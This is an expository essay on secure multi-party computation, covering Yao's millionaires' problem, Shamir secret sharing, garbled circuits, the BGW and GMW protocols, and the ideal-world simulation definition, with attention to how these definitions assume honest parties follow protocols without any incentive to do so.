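# The ideal-world definition of secure multi-party computation and why it ignores the incentives of participants

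## Computing a joint result without a trusted party

Secure multi-party computation is the branch of cryptography that studies how people or organisations can compute a joint result from their private data without showing that data to one another. A committee may want the outcome of a vote without anyone learning how a colleague voted. Companies may want the average salary in their industry without revealing their payrolls. Such groups need a protocol, a complete set of instructions for what each participant computes and which messages they send to whom, and a way to judge whether the protocol is safe.

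Cryptographers judge a protocol for joint computation by comparing it with an imagined arrangement in which a perfectly trustworthy outsider collects the data, does the computing and returns the results. They count the protocol as secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in that arrangement. The proofs assume that some of the participants follow the instructions. Whether following them is in a participant's interest is a question for game theory, the study of how people choose when the result also depends on what others choose.

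### The millionaires and the helper they lack

The standard first example comes from Yao's *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), in which two millionaires, Alice and Bob, want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth.

The millionaires' problem disappears if they have a friend whom both trust completely. Each privately tells the friend a figure, and the friend names the richer one and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers call this imagined, incorruptible helper the trusted party, and they call the function it computes, from everyone's inputs to everyone's outputs, the functionality. For the millionaires, the inputs are their two fortunes and both receive the same one-bit answer, but outputs can also differ between parties. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, describe a sealed-bid auction in which the auctioneer learns the winner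 and the price, the winner learns that she has won, and a losing bidder learns only that she has lost. A functionality can also be random, such as a fair coin toss that no party controls.

Even a perfectly reliable trusted party cannot protect everything. The output itself can reveal a lot. If fortunes are whole numbers of millions, with a minimum of one, and Bob has two million, then learning that Alice has less tells him that she has exactly one million. The trusted party also cannot check that the parties report their true inputs. Yao pointed out that, in a protocol too, nothing can stop Alice from acting throughout as if her fortune were some other number, so a protocol can at most prevent her from cheating in any other way.

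In practice, there is no trusted third party. A notary could sell the figures or have them stolen, and two rivals may not agree on a notary. Surprisingly, Yao's millionaires can find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, using only messages to each other.

Suppose Alice's fortune is *i* million and Bob's is *j* million, where *i* and *j* are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has published an encryption function that anyone can apply but only she can undo. Bob picks a large random number *x*, encrypts it with Alice's function to get *k*, and sends her *k* − *j* + 1. Alice does not know *j*, so she decrypts ten consecutive numbers, beginning with the one she received. The *j*-th result is *x*. The other nine look random, and Bob cannot work them out.

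Alice now picks a random prime number *p*, about half as long as the ten results, divides each result by it, and keeps the remainders. (If any two remainders are less than 2 apart, she tries another prime.) She leaves the first *i* remainders as they are, adds 1 to each of the rest, and sends Bob the list together with *p*. Bob looks only at the *j*-th entry. If it equals the remainder of his own *x*, Alice has not altered it, so she has at least *j* million. Otherwise she has less. If Alice has five million and Bob has three, the third entry is unaltered and Bob concludes that Alice is at least as rich as he is. If Bob has seven million instead, Alice has added 1 to the seventh entry, so he knows he is richer. He then tells Alice the answer.

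Alice learns nothing more from Bob's message because *k* looks random to her, so all ten values of *j* fit the message equally well. Bob can interpret only one entry of the list. The division by *p* is needed because, if Alice sent the full decrypted numbers, Bob could encrypt each of them again and see where the added 1s begin.

### Honest, semi-honest and malicious parties

Yao saw that Bob could still learn more than he should by doing extra computing afterwards on the messages he has. He could guess a number, encrypt it, and check whether the result is one of the ten that Alice decrypted. If it matched the ninth, he would learn whether Alice has nine million or more. Bob could also lie in the last step and tell Alice the wrong result.

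Cryptographers distinguish between these kinds of misbehaviour. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives, as Bob does when he goes on guessing. A malicious party may deviate in any way, such as by lying, sending nonsense or stopping halfway. Both count as corrupted. An honest party runs the protocol exactly as written and does nothing else with what it sees. "Honest" in this sense has little to do with good character. A participant who sends every message correctly but keeps a copy to study later counts as corrupted.

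With more than two parties, the corrupted ones may work together. Cryptographers model the worst case for the other parties as a single adversary who controls all the corrupted ones, pools what they know and coordinates what they do. The threshold is the largest number *t* of the *n* parties that may be corrupted while the guarantee still holds. With a threshold of 2 of 5, the guarantee holds whichever two parties the adversary controls, but it may fail if the adversary controls three.

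Yao also proved that for two parties there is a protocol in which cheating goes undetected with at most some tiny probability, fixed in advance, and neither party has to reveal its private information to prove that it behaved honestly. The theorem protects a participant against the other's cheating provided that the participant follows the protocol.

### Splitting a secret into shares

A threshold is easiest to see in secret sharing, which predates the millionaires' problem by three years. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

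In Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, a dealer who knows the secret splits it into *n* shares so that any *k* of them determine it, while any *k* − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. The secret therefore stays hidden from an adversary who controls up to *t* = *k* − 1 of the holders.

A dealer wants to split the secret number 4 among three holders so that any two of them can recover it. Two points determine a straight line, so she makes the secret the height of a line at *x* = 0. She picks the slope at random, say 2, which gives the line 4 + 2*x*. She then gives the holders one share each, the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 8 and 10. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11, so only the numbers from 0 to 10 occur.

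Any two holders can recover the line. The first and second see a rise of 8 − 6 = 2 over one place, so the slope is 2, and one step back from 6 gives 6 − 2 = 4. The second and third also find a slope of 2, and two steps back from 8 give 8 − 4 = 4. The first and third see a rise of 4 over two places, which is again a slope of 2, and one step back from 6 gives 4.

A single holder learns nothing about the secret from her share. Suppose the first holder has 6. If the secret were 9, the line would go from 9 to 6 in one step, so its slope would be −3, which is 8 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 6, and if it were 4, the slope would be 2. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer chose among the eleven slopes with equal probability, so seeing the 6 does not make any secret more or less likely than it was before.

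This works only with remainders. With ordinary whole numbers, the second holder could work out that the secret is even, because her 8 is the secret plus twice the slope. Shamir's general proof works the same way as the example, but uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 instead of the line and a prime larger than both the secret and *n* instead of 11.

One use he had in mind was protecting cryptographic keys. With two-of-three sharing, two shares can still restore the key if a fire destroys the third, but a thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key. Another use was letting a company require three executives to approve each cheque. Secret sharing later became a way to compute as well as store data. Each party distributes shares of its input, and the group calculates on the shares without reconstructing any input.

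Shamir recommended the scheme for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and he treated their conflicts as a matter of voting power. The choice of *k* lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it. The dealer in the example can ensure that any two holders are able to recover the 4, but not that they will want to.

### Rational parties and equilibria

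Game theorists use a number, called a utility, to express how much a party values an outcome. They assume that a rational party does whatever gives it the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is an idealisation, because it leaves out any dislike of risk. Katz's survey for cryptographers, *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, uses a small game to show what follows from this assumption. Alice chooses between the actions C and D while Bob chooses between C′ and D′, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The first number in each cell is Alice's utility and the second is Bob's.

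| | Bob plays C′ | Bob plays D′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays C** | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice plays D** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Alice and Bob play C and C′, each gets 10. Bob would get 1 if he alone switched, and Alice would still get 10 if she alone switched. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) describes strategies that counter one another, each being the best available reply to the rest. D and D′ also form a Nash equilibrium, in which each party gets 2. This one is strict, meaning that any party who deviates alone does worse, with Alice falling to 1 or Bob to 0.

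The equilibrium in which each player gets 10 is fragile because Alice never does worse with D than with C. She gets 10 either way if Bob plays C′, and 2 instead of 1 if he plays D′. C is therefore a weakly dominated strategy, one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose Alice thinks there is a small probability ε that Bob will play D′, perhaps by mistake. Then C gives her 10 − 9ε on average and D gives her 10 − 8ε, so any doubt about Bob makes D the better choice. If Bob expects her to play D, he does better with D′, and they get 2 each instead of 10.

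Katz thinks a rational party should arguably never play a weakly dominated strategy, but admits that the case is less clear than for a strategy that is always worse. Bob also needs more than a slight doubt about Alice to deviate. On the numbers in the table, he gains by leaving C′ only if he thinks Alice will play D with a probability above 9/11. Still, an agreement is unreliable if one party can abandon it without losing anything. Kol and Naor, in *Games for Exchanging Information*, prefer strict equilibria for this reason. In a strict equilibrium, any deviation makes the deviating party worse off, so a small change in what a party believes about the others hardly affects its best choice.

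From the participants' point of view, a protocol is a recommended strategy, and one can ask whether they have an incentive to follow it. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked this about Shamir's secret-sharing scheme. They found that if participants want to learn the secret and prefer that the others don't, staying silent weakly dominates sending their shares.

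None of this contradicts a security proof. Katz calls the cryptographic and game-theoretic viewpoints incomparable, because a cryptographer has to guard against attackers who do damage even when this harms themselves, while a game theorist may ignore such attackers but cannot assume that anyone will follow the protocol. The cryptographic model assumes that honest parties "blindly follow their instructions", in the words of Dodis and Rabin, and gives them no motive for doing so.

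Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) separate assumptions about the state of the world, such as the hardness of a mathematical problem, from assumptions about behaviour, such as an honest majority, in *Pseudo-Equilibria*. They argue that a proof that assumes an honest majority does not make a protocol stable once its participants are rational, and they construct a blockchain game in which a protocol with such a proof is unstable. The proof establishes what happens if enough parties follow the protocol, but not why they would follow it.

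## 1982 to 1988: the first general protocols and the obedience they assume

The millionaires' protocol only compares two numbers. In the same paper, Yao posed the general problem, in which any number of people want to compute a function of their private numbers. By 1988 cryptographers had protocols for every function that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time. These protocols break the function into small steps and carry out each step on data that nobody can read.

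The steps come from writing the function as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes one or two values and passes its result along a wire to the next gate. AND and NOT gates are enough to compute any function. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. Addition and multiplication are also enough, as Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen (2009) explain in *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction*, because for bits *a* and *b*, the product *ab* is the AND of *a* and *b*, and 1 − *a* is the NOT of *a*. Parties who can add and multiply hidden numbers can therefore compute any function on them.

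### A garbled circuit for two parties

Yao's general protocol for two parties dates from 1986. According to Snyder's history of the protocol, Yao never published it and first described it in a talk. The first full proof came twenty years later, from Lindell and Pinkas (2006), in *A Proof of Security of Yao's Protocol for Two-Party Computation*. Alice prepares an encrypted version of the circuit, now known as a garbled circuit, and Bob evaluates it:

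1. Alice picks two random keys for every wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. A key by itself gives no hint which bit it stands for.
2. For each gate, she encrypts one output key for each of the four combinations of input bits, using the two input keys for that combination. For an AND gate, three of the four entries contain the output key for 0 and one contains the key for 1. She shuffles the entries and sends Bob the tables for all the gates.
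3. She also sends him the keys for her own input bits, which look random to him.
4. Bob gets the keys for his input bits through oblivious transfer, a smaller protocol in which Alice offers two messages and Bob receives the one he chooses. Alice does not learn which one he chose, and Bob learns nothing about the other.
5. Bob now has one key for each input wire. At every gate he can open exactly one entry, which gives him one key for the next wire. At the end, a table from Alice translates the last key into 0 or 1, and he tells her the result.

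*How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987), by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gives a short protocol for oblivious transfer. Alice has two secret bits and, as in the millionaires' protocol, publishes a function *f* that only she can invert. Bob picks two random numbers, applies *f* to the one in the position of the bit he wants, and sends her the result along with the other number unchanged. Alice inverts *f* on both. From each result she derives one bit that nobody can predict without knowing that result, and she uses the two derived bits to mask her secrets. Bob can unmask the secret he wants because he started with the corresponding result, but he would have to invert *f* to unmask the other. Alice can't tell which bit he wants, because she sees two random numbers either way.

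This works only if Bob follows the protocol. If he applies *f* to both of his numbers, he can read both secrets without Alice noticing. In a garbled circuit, he would then have both keys for each of his input wires and could evaluate the circuit on any input he liked. In the millionaires' problem, he could try one fortune after another until the answer changed, which would tell him exactly how much Alice has. The proof by Lindell and Pinkas covers only semi-honest parties, who do not deviate from the protocol in this way.

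### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

In *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (1988), Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson found a way for larger groups to compute without encryption. They assumed a private channel between every two parties and built on Shamir's secret sharing. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached almost the same results at the same time.

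Suppose three parties hold shares of the secret number 4. As before, the shares are the heights of the line 4 + 2*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The parties also hold shares of a second secret, 5, from the line 5 + 3*x*. Each party adds its two shares, and then separately multiplies them:

| | First party | Second party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
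| Shares of 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Sums of the shares | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Products of the shares | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The sums are correct shares of 4 + 5 = 9, because the two lines add up to the line 9 + 5*x*, whose heights are 3, 8 and 2. Any two parties can therefore recover the 9 in the usual way. The parties don't need to send any messages to do this addition, and multiplying a shared number by a publicly known constant is just as easy.

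The products are harder to use. The product of the two lines is (4 + 2*x*)(5 + 3*x*) = 20 + 22*x* + 6*x*², which is 9 + 6*x*² modulo 11. Its constant term is the correct secret, since 4 × 5 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11. (The sum is also 9, but only by coincidence. In a real computation, the prime would be larger than any possible result.) However, 9 + 6*x*² has degree two, so its heights 4, 0 and 8 do not lie on a line. If the first two parties drew a line through their points to recover the secret, they would get 8, and the last two would get 6.

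Three points determine a polynomial of degree two, so all three parties together could still recover the secret. It is the polynomial's value at *x* = 0, which always equals three times the first height, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that gives 12 − 0 + 8 = 20, or 9 modulo 11. But multiplying this polynomial by another such product would raise the degree to four, and the parties would then need five points. They therefore have to bring the degree back down to one after each multiplication, without revealing the 9.

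They do this by sharing their shares. In the version that Cramer and colleagues describe, each party treats its product as a new secret, draws a random line through it and gives each party one share. Each party then combines the three shares it now has, using the same weights of 3, −3 and 1:

| | First party | Second party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first party's 4, from 4 + 5*x* | 9 | 3 | 8 |
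| Shares of the second party's 0, from 0 + 2*x* | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Shares of the third party's 8, from 8 + *x* | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 × first − 3 × second + third | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The new shares 8, 7 and 6 lie on the line 9 − *x*, so the parties hold 9 in the same form they started with, and any two of them could recover it. This works because a weighted sum of lines is a line, and at *x* = 0 the weighted sum of 4, 0 and 8 is 9. No single party learns anything from this step, because it sees only one point on each of the others' random lines.

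The original step of 1988 was longer. Every party dealt shares of a random polynomial of degree two whose value at *x* = 0 was zero. Adding these shares to the products left the secret unchanged but made the other coefficients random. The parties then removed the *x*² term by computing the shares of the shortened polynomial as fixed weighted sums of the old shares. Without the added randomness, removing the *x*² term from the example's 9 + 6*x*² would leave the constant 9, and every party's new share would be the secret itself.

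To compute a function, the parties share their inputs, work through the circuit gate by gate, and send their shares of the result to whoever is meant to have it. With a threshold of *t*, the shares lie on polynomials of degree *t* and their products on polynomials of degree 2*t*, which take 2*t* + 1 points to determine. The method therefore needs *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1, which means an honest majority.

### When a party sends false shares

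A malicious party can also send false shares. Suppose the three parties want to reveal the sum, whose shares are 3, 8 and 2, and the third party sends 6 instead of 2. The numbers 3, 8 and 6 are not on a line, so the others can see that somebody lied, but not who. If there is a fourth party, whose share would be 7, they can identify the liar. Among 3, 8, 6 and 7, the only three numbers on a line are the first, second and fourth, so everyone can discard the 6. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) explains the general rule by treating the shares as an error-correcting code. The honest parties can correct *t* false shares if *n* is at least 3*t* + 1.

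A malicious party can also hand out shares of its input that fit no polynomial of the right degree. Ben-Or and colleagues therefore have the party dealing the shares also send additional values that any two recipients can compare. If more than *t* parties complain, at least one of them must be honest, so the dealer must be cheating, and the others replace its input with zero. They also assign a default input to any party that refuses to take part. Multiplication needs further checks, because each party has to show that the number it reshares is the product of its two shares. The 1988 paper is an extended abstract that leaves out several proofs. When Asharov and Lindell wrote out the full proof, they had to add a new multiplication step, which seems necessary when a quarter or more of the parties are corrupted.

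### Proving that a message follows the protocol

Goldreich and colleagues had already dealt with cheating in a different way in 1987. They began with a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties and gave a general method, now known as a compiler, for making it secure against a malicious minority. Yao had pointed out in 1982 that two parties can expose any cheating by revealing all their private calculations afterwards. This also reveals their inputs, so the compiler instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

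The compiler has three parts, which Goldreich (1998), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, proves secure in detail:

- **Commitment.** Each party commits to its input, which is like putting it in a sealed envelope. The others cannot read it, and the party cannot change it later. If the protocol relies on an honest majority, the party also shares its input so that any majority can recover it and no minority can.
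- **Joint coin tossing.** The parties together produce a supply of random bits for each party. Only that party knows them, but it has no influence on what they are.
- **Proofs.** The parties run the semi-honest protocol, and each message comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it is exactly what the protocol prescribes, given the sender's committed input, its random bits and the messages it has received.

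Oblivious transfer shows why the proofs don't work without the joint coin tossing. Bob can cheat by sending *f*(*x*) for some *x* he knows instead of a random number. Since *f*(*x*) could also have come up at random, he could truthfully prove that an honest party might have sent his message. The proof catches him only if he must show that his message follows from random bits he did not choose.

The compiler can make a party stick to its input but, like the millionaires' protocol, cannot make the party use its true input. Goldreich and colleagues define a party's input as whatever it committed to. Goldreich points out that the other parties can rule out a false input only if they have some way to check it.

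A protocol also cannot make a party continue to the end. If a majority of the parties are honest, they can recover the input and random bits of a party that stops, and compute its remaining messages themselves. When one of two parties is corrupted, there is no honest majority, and the corrupted party may stop after learning the result but before sending the message that would let the other learn it. Cleve proved in 1986 that without an honest majority no protocol can rule this out in general. The theorem for two parties therefore guarantees only security with abort, a weaker property under which a corrupted party may take its output and stop the other from getting one.

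### How many parties may be corrupted

Ben-Or and colleagues showed that parties with private channels can compute any function with perfect security if *t* is below *n*/2 for semi-honest parties, or *n*/3 for malicious ones. Perfect security means the guarantee holds with no chance of error, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. They also proved both limits are tight, meaning that beyond them there are functions for which no protocol works.

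The limit of *n*/2 comes from the two-party case, for which Cramer and colleagues give this argument. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a bit and want to know the AND of the two. If Alice's bit is 0, the result is 0 whatever Bob has, so she should learn nothing about his bit. But she can find it out by checking whether the messages they exchanged would also have been possible if she had 1. If Bob has 0, the messages must be possible in both cases, because he must not be able to tell which bit Alice has. If Bob has 1, they cannot be, because the result would then have been 1. For larger groups, the same argument applies to two halves that each act as one party.

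Alice may need an enormous amount of computing for this check. If certain mathematical problems are hard enough, she cannot carry it out, which is why a garbled circuit can work for two parties. Cramer and colleagues list the limits on *t* for the different settings:

| | Semi-honest | Malicious, with broadcast | Malicious, without broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect security | below *n*/2 | below *n*/3 | below *n*/3 |
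| Tiny chance of error, unlimited adversary | below *n*/2 | below *n*/2 | below *n*/3 |
| Adversary who cannot solve certain hard problems | below *n* | below *n*/2 | below *n*/2 |

A broadcast channel guarantees that everyone receives the same message, even from a corrupted sender. Without one, a malicious party can send different messages to different parties, and if a third or more of the parties are malicious, the honest ones may be unable to agree on what a malicious party sent. Rabin and Ben-Or showed in 1989 that, with broadcast and a tiny chance of error, an honest majority is enough. Under cryptographic assumptions, an honest majority is enough even without a broadcast channel, because parties can sign their messages to prove who said what. Public-key encryption can also replace the private channels if the parties know whom they are talking to.

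These limits apply to protocols that must work for every function, but some functions are easier. Sums need no multiplication, so semi-honest companies can compute the average salary in their industry without learning anything else, even if all but one of them collude. Asharov and Lindell show that this requires no cryptographic assumption.

In 1991 it was still unclear exactly what these theorems meant. In *The Round Complexity of Secure Protocols*, Rogaway (1991) complained that cryptographers had no generally accepted definition of a secure protocol and could not really prove anything without one.

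### What the honest parties have to do

The table gives the number of parties that may be corrupted. The theorems assume that the others, the honest parties, choose their numbers at random, keep their shares to themselves, check the proofs they receive, and finish the work of anyone who drops out. In the example with three parties, the secret 4 stays hidden only if the first two do not compare their shares of 6 and 8. They could do that in a private conversation the next day, and the protocol's messages would show no sign of it.

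The compiler depends even more on honest parties. To handle a party that stops, it lets any majority recover that party's input without its cooperation. A majority that was merely curious could do the same to a party that had followed every instruction.

Goldreich and colleagues state their theorem for players who are "willing to play", but they call this "a technical condition rather than a psychological one". Players count as willing once they have committed to their inputs and received their random bits. Nobody can force them to complete this stage, but they learn nothing during it that could help them decide whether to leave. After that, according to the paper, the other players can force a player to go through with any game. These other players are the honest majority, whom nobody can force to follow the protocol.

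The paper does discuss people with interests of their own. It describes negotiating a contract, voting and playing poker as games with payoffs, and criticises game theorists for studying how to choose good moves while neglecting how people can play a game without a trusted party. The theorem fills this gap for any game, provided that more than half of the players are honest. But the payoffs apply only to moves within the game. An honest poker player chooses her moves to win money, but she follows the protocol that deals the cards even if she could win more by cheating.

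The paper also describes a semi-honest party with a motive, a voter who respects the majority's opinion and so does not want to falsify the count, but would like to know who voted for whom. Ben-Or and colleagues instead write about faulty processors, whose faults are either "gossip" (semi-honest behaviour) or "Byzantine" (malicious behaviour). In these terms, one can ask how many processors may fail without considering motives.

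Rogaway comes closest to giving a reason why parties would obey. He writes that a player's willingness to take part rests on the promise that the protocol will compute the right result and protect the player's input. That is a reason to join, but a weak reason to follow the instructions afterwards. A protocol that copes better with cheating depends less on any one party's obedience, so that party loses less by cheating. If the protocol tolerates *t* corrupted parties, everyone, including the cheat, still gets the right result when one party cheats. Two parties who secretly compare their shares also get the right result, and their own inputs are no less safe.

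## 1986 to 2001: security defined by comparison with an ideal world

In the 1980s, each paper on joint computation listed the properties its own protocol should have, and the list varied from paper to paper. Gordon writes in *On Fairness in Secure Computation* (2010) that most of the early definitions missed some possible attack, although the protocols themselves were sound. In 1998, more than ten years after the first general theorems, Goldreich complained that full proofs of them still could not be found.

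### Why a list of requirements fails

The two most obvious requirements are correctness, meaning that the honest parties get the right result, and secrecy, meaning that the adversary learns nothing beyond the inputs and outputs of the parties it controls. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (2000) describes a simple protocol that meets both and is still useless. Alice and Bob each have a bit and want to know the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. Alice sends her bit to Bob, and Bob announces the result.

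The protocol keeps secret everything that can be kept secret, because anyone who knows one of the bits and the exclusive-or can work out the other bit anyway. It is also correct in the sense that whatever Bob announces is the exclusive-or of Alice's bit and some bit that Bob could have had, and he is free to use a false input. Yet Bob controls the result, because he can announce whichever bit he wants.

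The obvious fix is to add a third requirement, that corrupted parties choose their inputs without knowing anybody else's. Sealed-bid auctions need this so that no bidder can bid exactly one dollar more than a rival. But the three requirements are hard to state precisely. In *How To Simulate It*, Lindell (2017) considers calling a result correct if it fits some possible input of the corrupted party. Such an input may exist but be infeasible to compute, or it may be easy to find only for someone who already knows the honest party's input.

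Canetti concluded that correctness and secrecy are "intertwined". Defining what the adversary may learn requires defining the correct output, and the output is correct only if the adversary chose its inputs without knowing the others. Beaver had already complained in 1991, in *Foundations of Secure Interactive Computing*, of "an ad hoc collection of desirable properties", with definitions so varied that nobody could compare the proofs.

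### Simulation in encryption and zero knowledge

Cryptographers had met a similar difficulty with encryption. An eavesdropper should learn nothing from an encrypted message, but may already know something about it, for example that it is in English. Cryptographers solved this by comparing two people with the same prior knowledge, one who sees the encrypted message and one who sees only its length. The encryption is secure if the second person can work out anything the first can, with almost the same probability.

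In the proof Lindell describes, the second person uses the eavesdropper's program. She picks a key herself, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, runs the program on the result, and gives its answer as her own. If the program did noticeably worse on the encrypted zeros than on the encrypted message, someone could use it to tell the two encryptions apart, which a good encryption scheme rules out. Cryptographers call the second person a simulator because she simulates the attack on behalf of the attacker.

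Goldreich and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs to make parties show that their messages followed the protocol. These proofs rest on the same idea. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that she can colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points have different colours. She shuffles the colours, commits to the colour of every point, and lets Bob name one link. She opens the two commitments at its ends, and Bob checks that the colours differ. They repeat this many times with new shuffles, so Alice would almost certainly fail a check if she had no valid colouring.

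A simulator can produce Bob's side of this conversation without knowing any colouring. It guesses which link Bob will name, commits to two different random colours at its ends, and fills the other commitments with arbitrary values. If Bob's program names another link, the simulator restarts the program from an earlier state and tries again, a technique called rewinding. Bob cannot see into the commitments, so a successful attempt looks to him like a real conversation with Alice. He could have produced the whole conversation without her, so her proof teaches him nothing except that her claim is true.

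### From legal faults to an explicit ideal world

In a joint computation, corrupted parties are supposed to learn their own outputs, and they can influence the outputs of others through their choice of inputs. In *Fair Computation of General Functions in Presence of Immoral Majority* (1990), Goldwasser and Levin asked which kinds of misbehaviour no protocol can prevent. Corrupted parties can pool their inputs and change them before the protocol begins, and they can replace their own outputs after it ends. Goldwasser and Levin called such conduct "immoral but legal". They defined a protocol as robust if every attack on it has the same effect as some legal misbehaviour, and they derived correctness, privacy and the independence of inputs from this single condition.

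Gordon dates the modern definition to two similar papers of 1991, one by Beaver and the other Micali and Rogaway's *Secure Computation (Preliminary Report)*. Micali and Rogaway had a trusted party in mind but did not write one into their definition. They required that each party's messages determine the input and output it effectively used, and that a simulator reproduce the conversation in one pass, without rewinding. These requirements were stricter than necessary. Canetti points out that they rule out a protocol in which one party sends another a bit over a private channel, which is surely secure. The simulator would have to produce the message before it was allowed to know the bit.

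Beaver defined security by comparing protocols with each other. One protocol is at least as secure as another if an interface can turn every attack on the first into an attack on the second with the same results. A protocol is secure if it is at least as secure as one in which a trusted party does the computation. Beaver also ruled out rewinding, but set no limit on how much computing the translated attack might need.

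Canetti's 2000 version kept Beaver's comparison but changed both of these points. It allows rewinding, without which zero-knowledge proofs would be of little use inside a larger protocol, and it requires the simulator to be about as efficient as the attacker. Two earlier versions of the definition, from 1995 and 1996, had required a protocol to stay secure even when uncorrupted parties deviated in ways the others could not detect. Canetti dropped this requirement in 2000, and the definition now assumes that uncorrupted parties follow the protocol exactly.

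### The definition for two parties

Lindell's tutorial gives the standard definition for two parties, one of whom is corrupted. Alice has an input *x* and Bob an input *y*. The adversary controls one of them and may also have some extra information *z* from elsewhere. Everyone knows a security parameter *n*, a number such as the length of a key, which the parties can raise to make attacks harder. In the ideal world, the execution goes as follows:

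1. The honest party sends its input to the trusted party. The adversary sends the corrupted party's input, another input of the same length, or a message to abort.
2. If the adversary aborts here, the trusted party tells the honest party so, and the execution ends.
3. Otherwise, the trusted party computes the functionality *f* on the two inputs it has received and sends the corrupted party's output to the adversary.
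4. The adversary tells the trusted party to continue or to abort. If it continues, the honest party receives its output. If it aborts, the honest party receives only a notice of the abort.
5. The honest party outputs exactly what it received. The adversary outputs anything it can efficiently compute from what it has seen.

The real world has no trusted party. The honest party follows the protocol, which Lindell calls π, and outputs what π prescribes. The adversary sends any messages it likes on behalf of the corrupted party, and may output a complete record of what it saw. Each execution produces a pair of outputs, one from the honest party and one from the adversary. The pair is random because the parties, the adversary and sometimes the functionality toss coins.

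The protocol π securely computes *f* with abort if for every efficient real-world adversary *A* there is an efficient ideal-world adversary *S* such that, whichever party *i* is corrupted,

IDEAL(*f*, *S*, *i*; *x*, *y*, *z*, *n*) ≈ REAL(π, *A*, *i*; *x*, *y*, *z*, *n*)

for all inputs *x* and *y* of equal length, all *z* and all *n*. Here IDEAL and REAL are the two random pairs, and *S* is the simulator. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the pairs apart. Put exactly, for every efficient algorithm *D* that looks at a pair and answers 0 or 1, there is a function μ such that

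|Pr[*D*(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[*D*(REAL) = 1]| ≤ μ(*n*).

The function μ must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every higher power of 1/*n* as *n* grows. The same μ must work for all inputs. Otherwise, as Lindell shows for zero-knowledge proofs, the condition would be worthless, because the simulator could fail whenever *n* was small compared with the statement to be proved, and for larger *n* it would have time to find the secret by trying every possibility.

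The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. The simulator may depend on the adversary *A*. It usually runs *A* as a subroutine, plays the honest party's role in that interaction, and communicates with the trusted party itself. But the same simulator has to work for all inputs. If it could be chosen after the inputs, the honest party's secret could be written into it, and it could then reproduce any leak. Canetti adds that it is enough to find a simulator for a single adversary, one that reads a program from *z* and runs it, because any attack can be written into *z*.

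Limiting the simulator's computing power rules out protocols that reveal what a party could otherwise learn only through an infeasible computation. Suppose Alice and Bob, with inputs *x* and *y*, want to compute *g*(*x* ⊕ *y*), where ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or of two strings and *g* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. They could both announce their inputs and calculate the answer. In the ideal world Bob would get only the answer, and he would have to invert *g* to find *x*. A simulator with unlimited time could do that, so without the limit this protocol would count as secure, as Canetti shows.

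The definition assumes that exactly one party is corrupted. If neither party is corrupted, the protocol only has to give both the right outputs, and encryption protects them from eavesdroppers. If both are corrupted, Lindell remarks, there is nothing left to protect. The definition therefore guarantees nothing when Alice and Bob each depart from the protocol for their own reasons.

### Why the honest party's output belongs in the comparison

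Suppose a corrupted Bob always announces 1 in the exclusive-or protocol. His record of the conversation contains only Alice's bit. A simulator can reproduce that bit because it learns the exclusive-or from the trusted party. A definition that compared only what the adversary learns would therefore count the protocol as secure.

Alice's output reveals the attack, because in the real world it is always 1. In the ideal world, the simulator has to send a bit to the trusted party before it learns anything about Alice's bit. If it sends 1 with probability *p*, Alice outputs 1 with probability at most *p* when her bit is 0 and at most 1 − *p* when her bit is 1. So for at least one value of her bit, she outputs 1 at most half the time. A test that looks only at her output can tell the two worlds apart on that input, so no simulator exists and the protocol is insecure.

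The definition also has to compare the two parties' outputs as a pair, even against a semi-honest adversary. Canetti's example is a functionality that gives Alice a random bit and gives Bob nothing. In a bad protocol for this, Alice tosses a coin, outputs the result, and also sends it to Bob, whose instructions are to ignore it. A simulator can show Bob's program a fresh random bit, so Alice's output and what Bob sees are each a fair coin in both worlds. Comparing them separately therefore misses the difference, which is that the two bits always match in the real world but match only half the time in the ideal world.

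### A simulator at work

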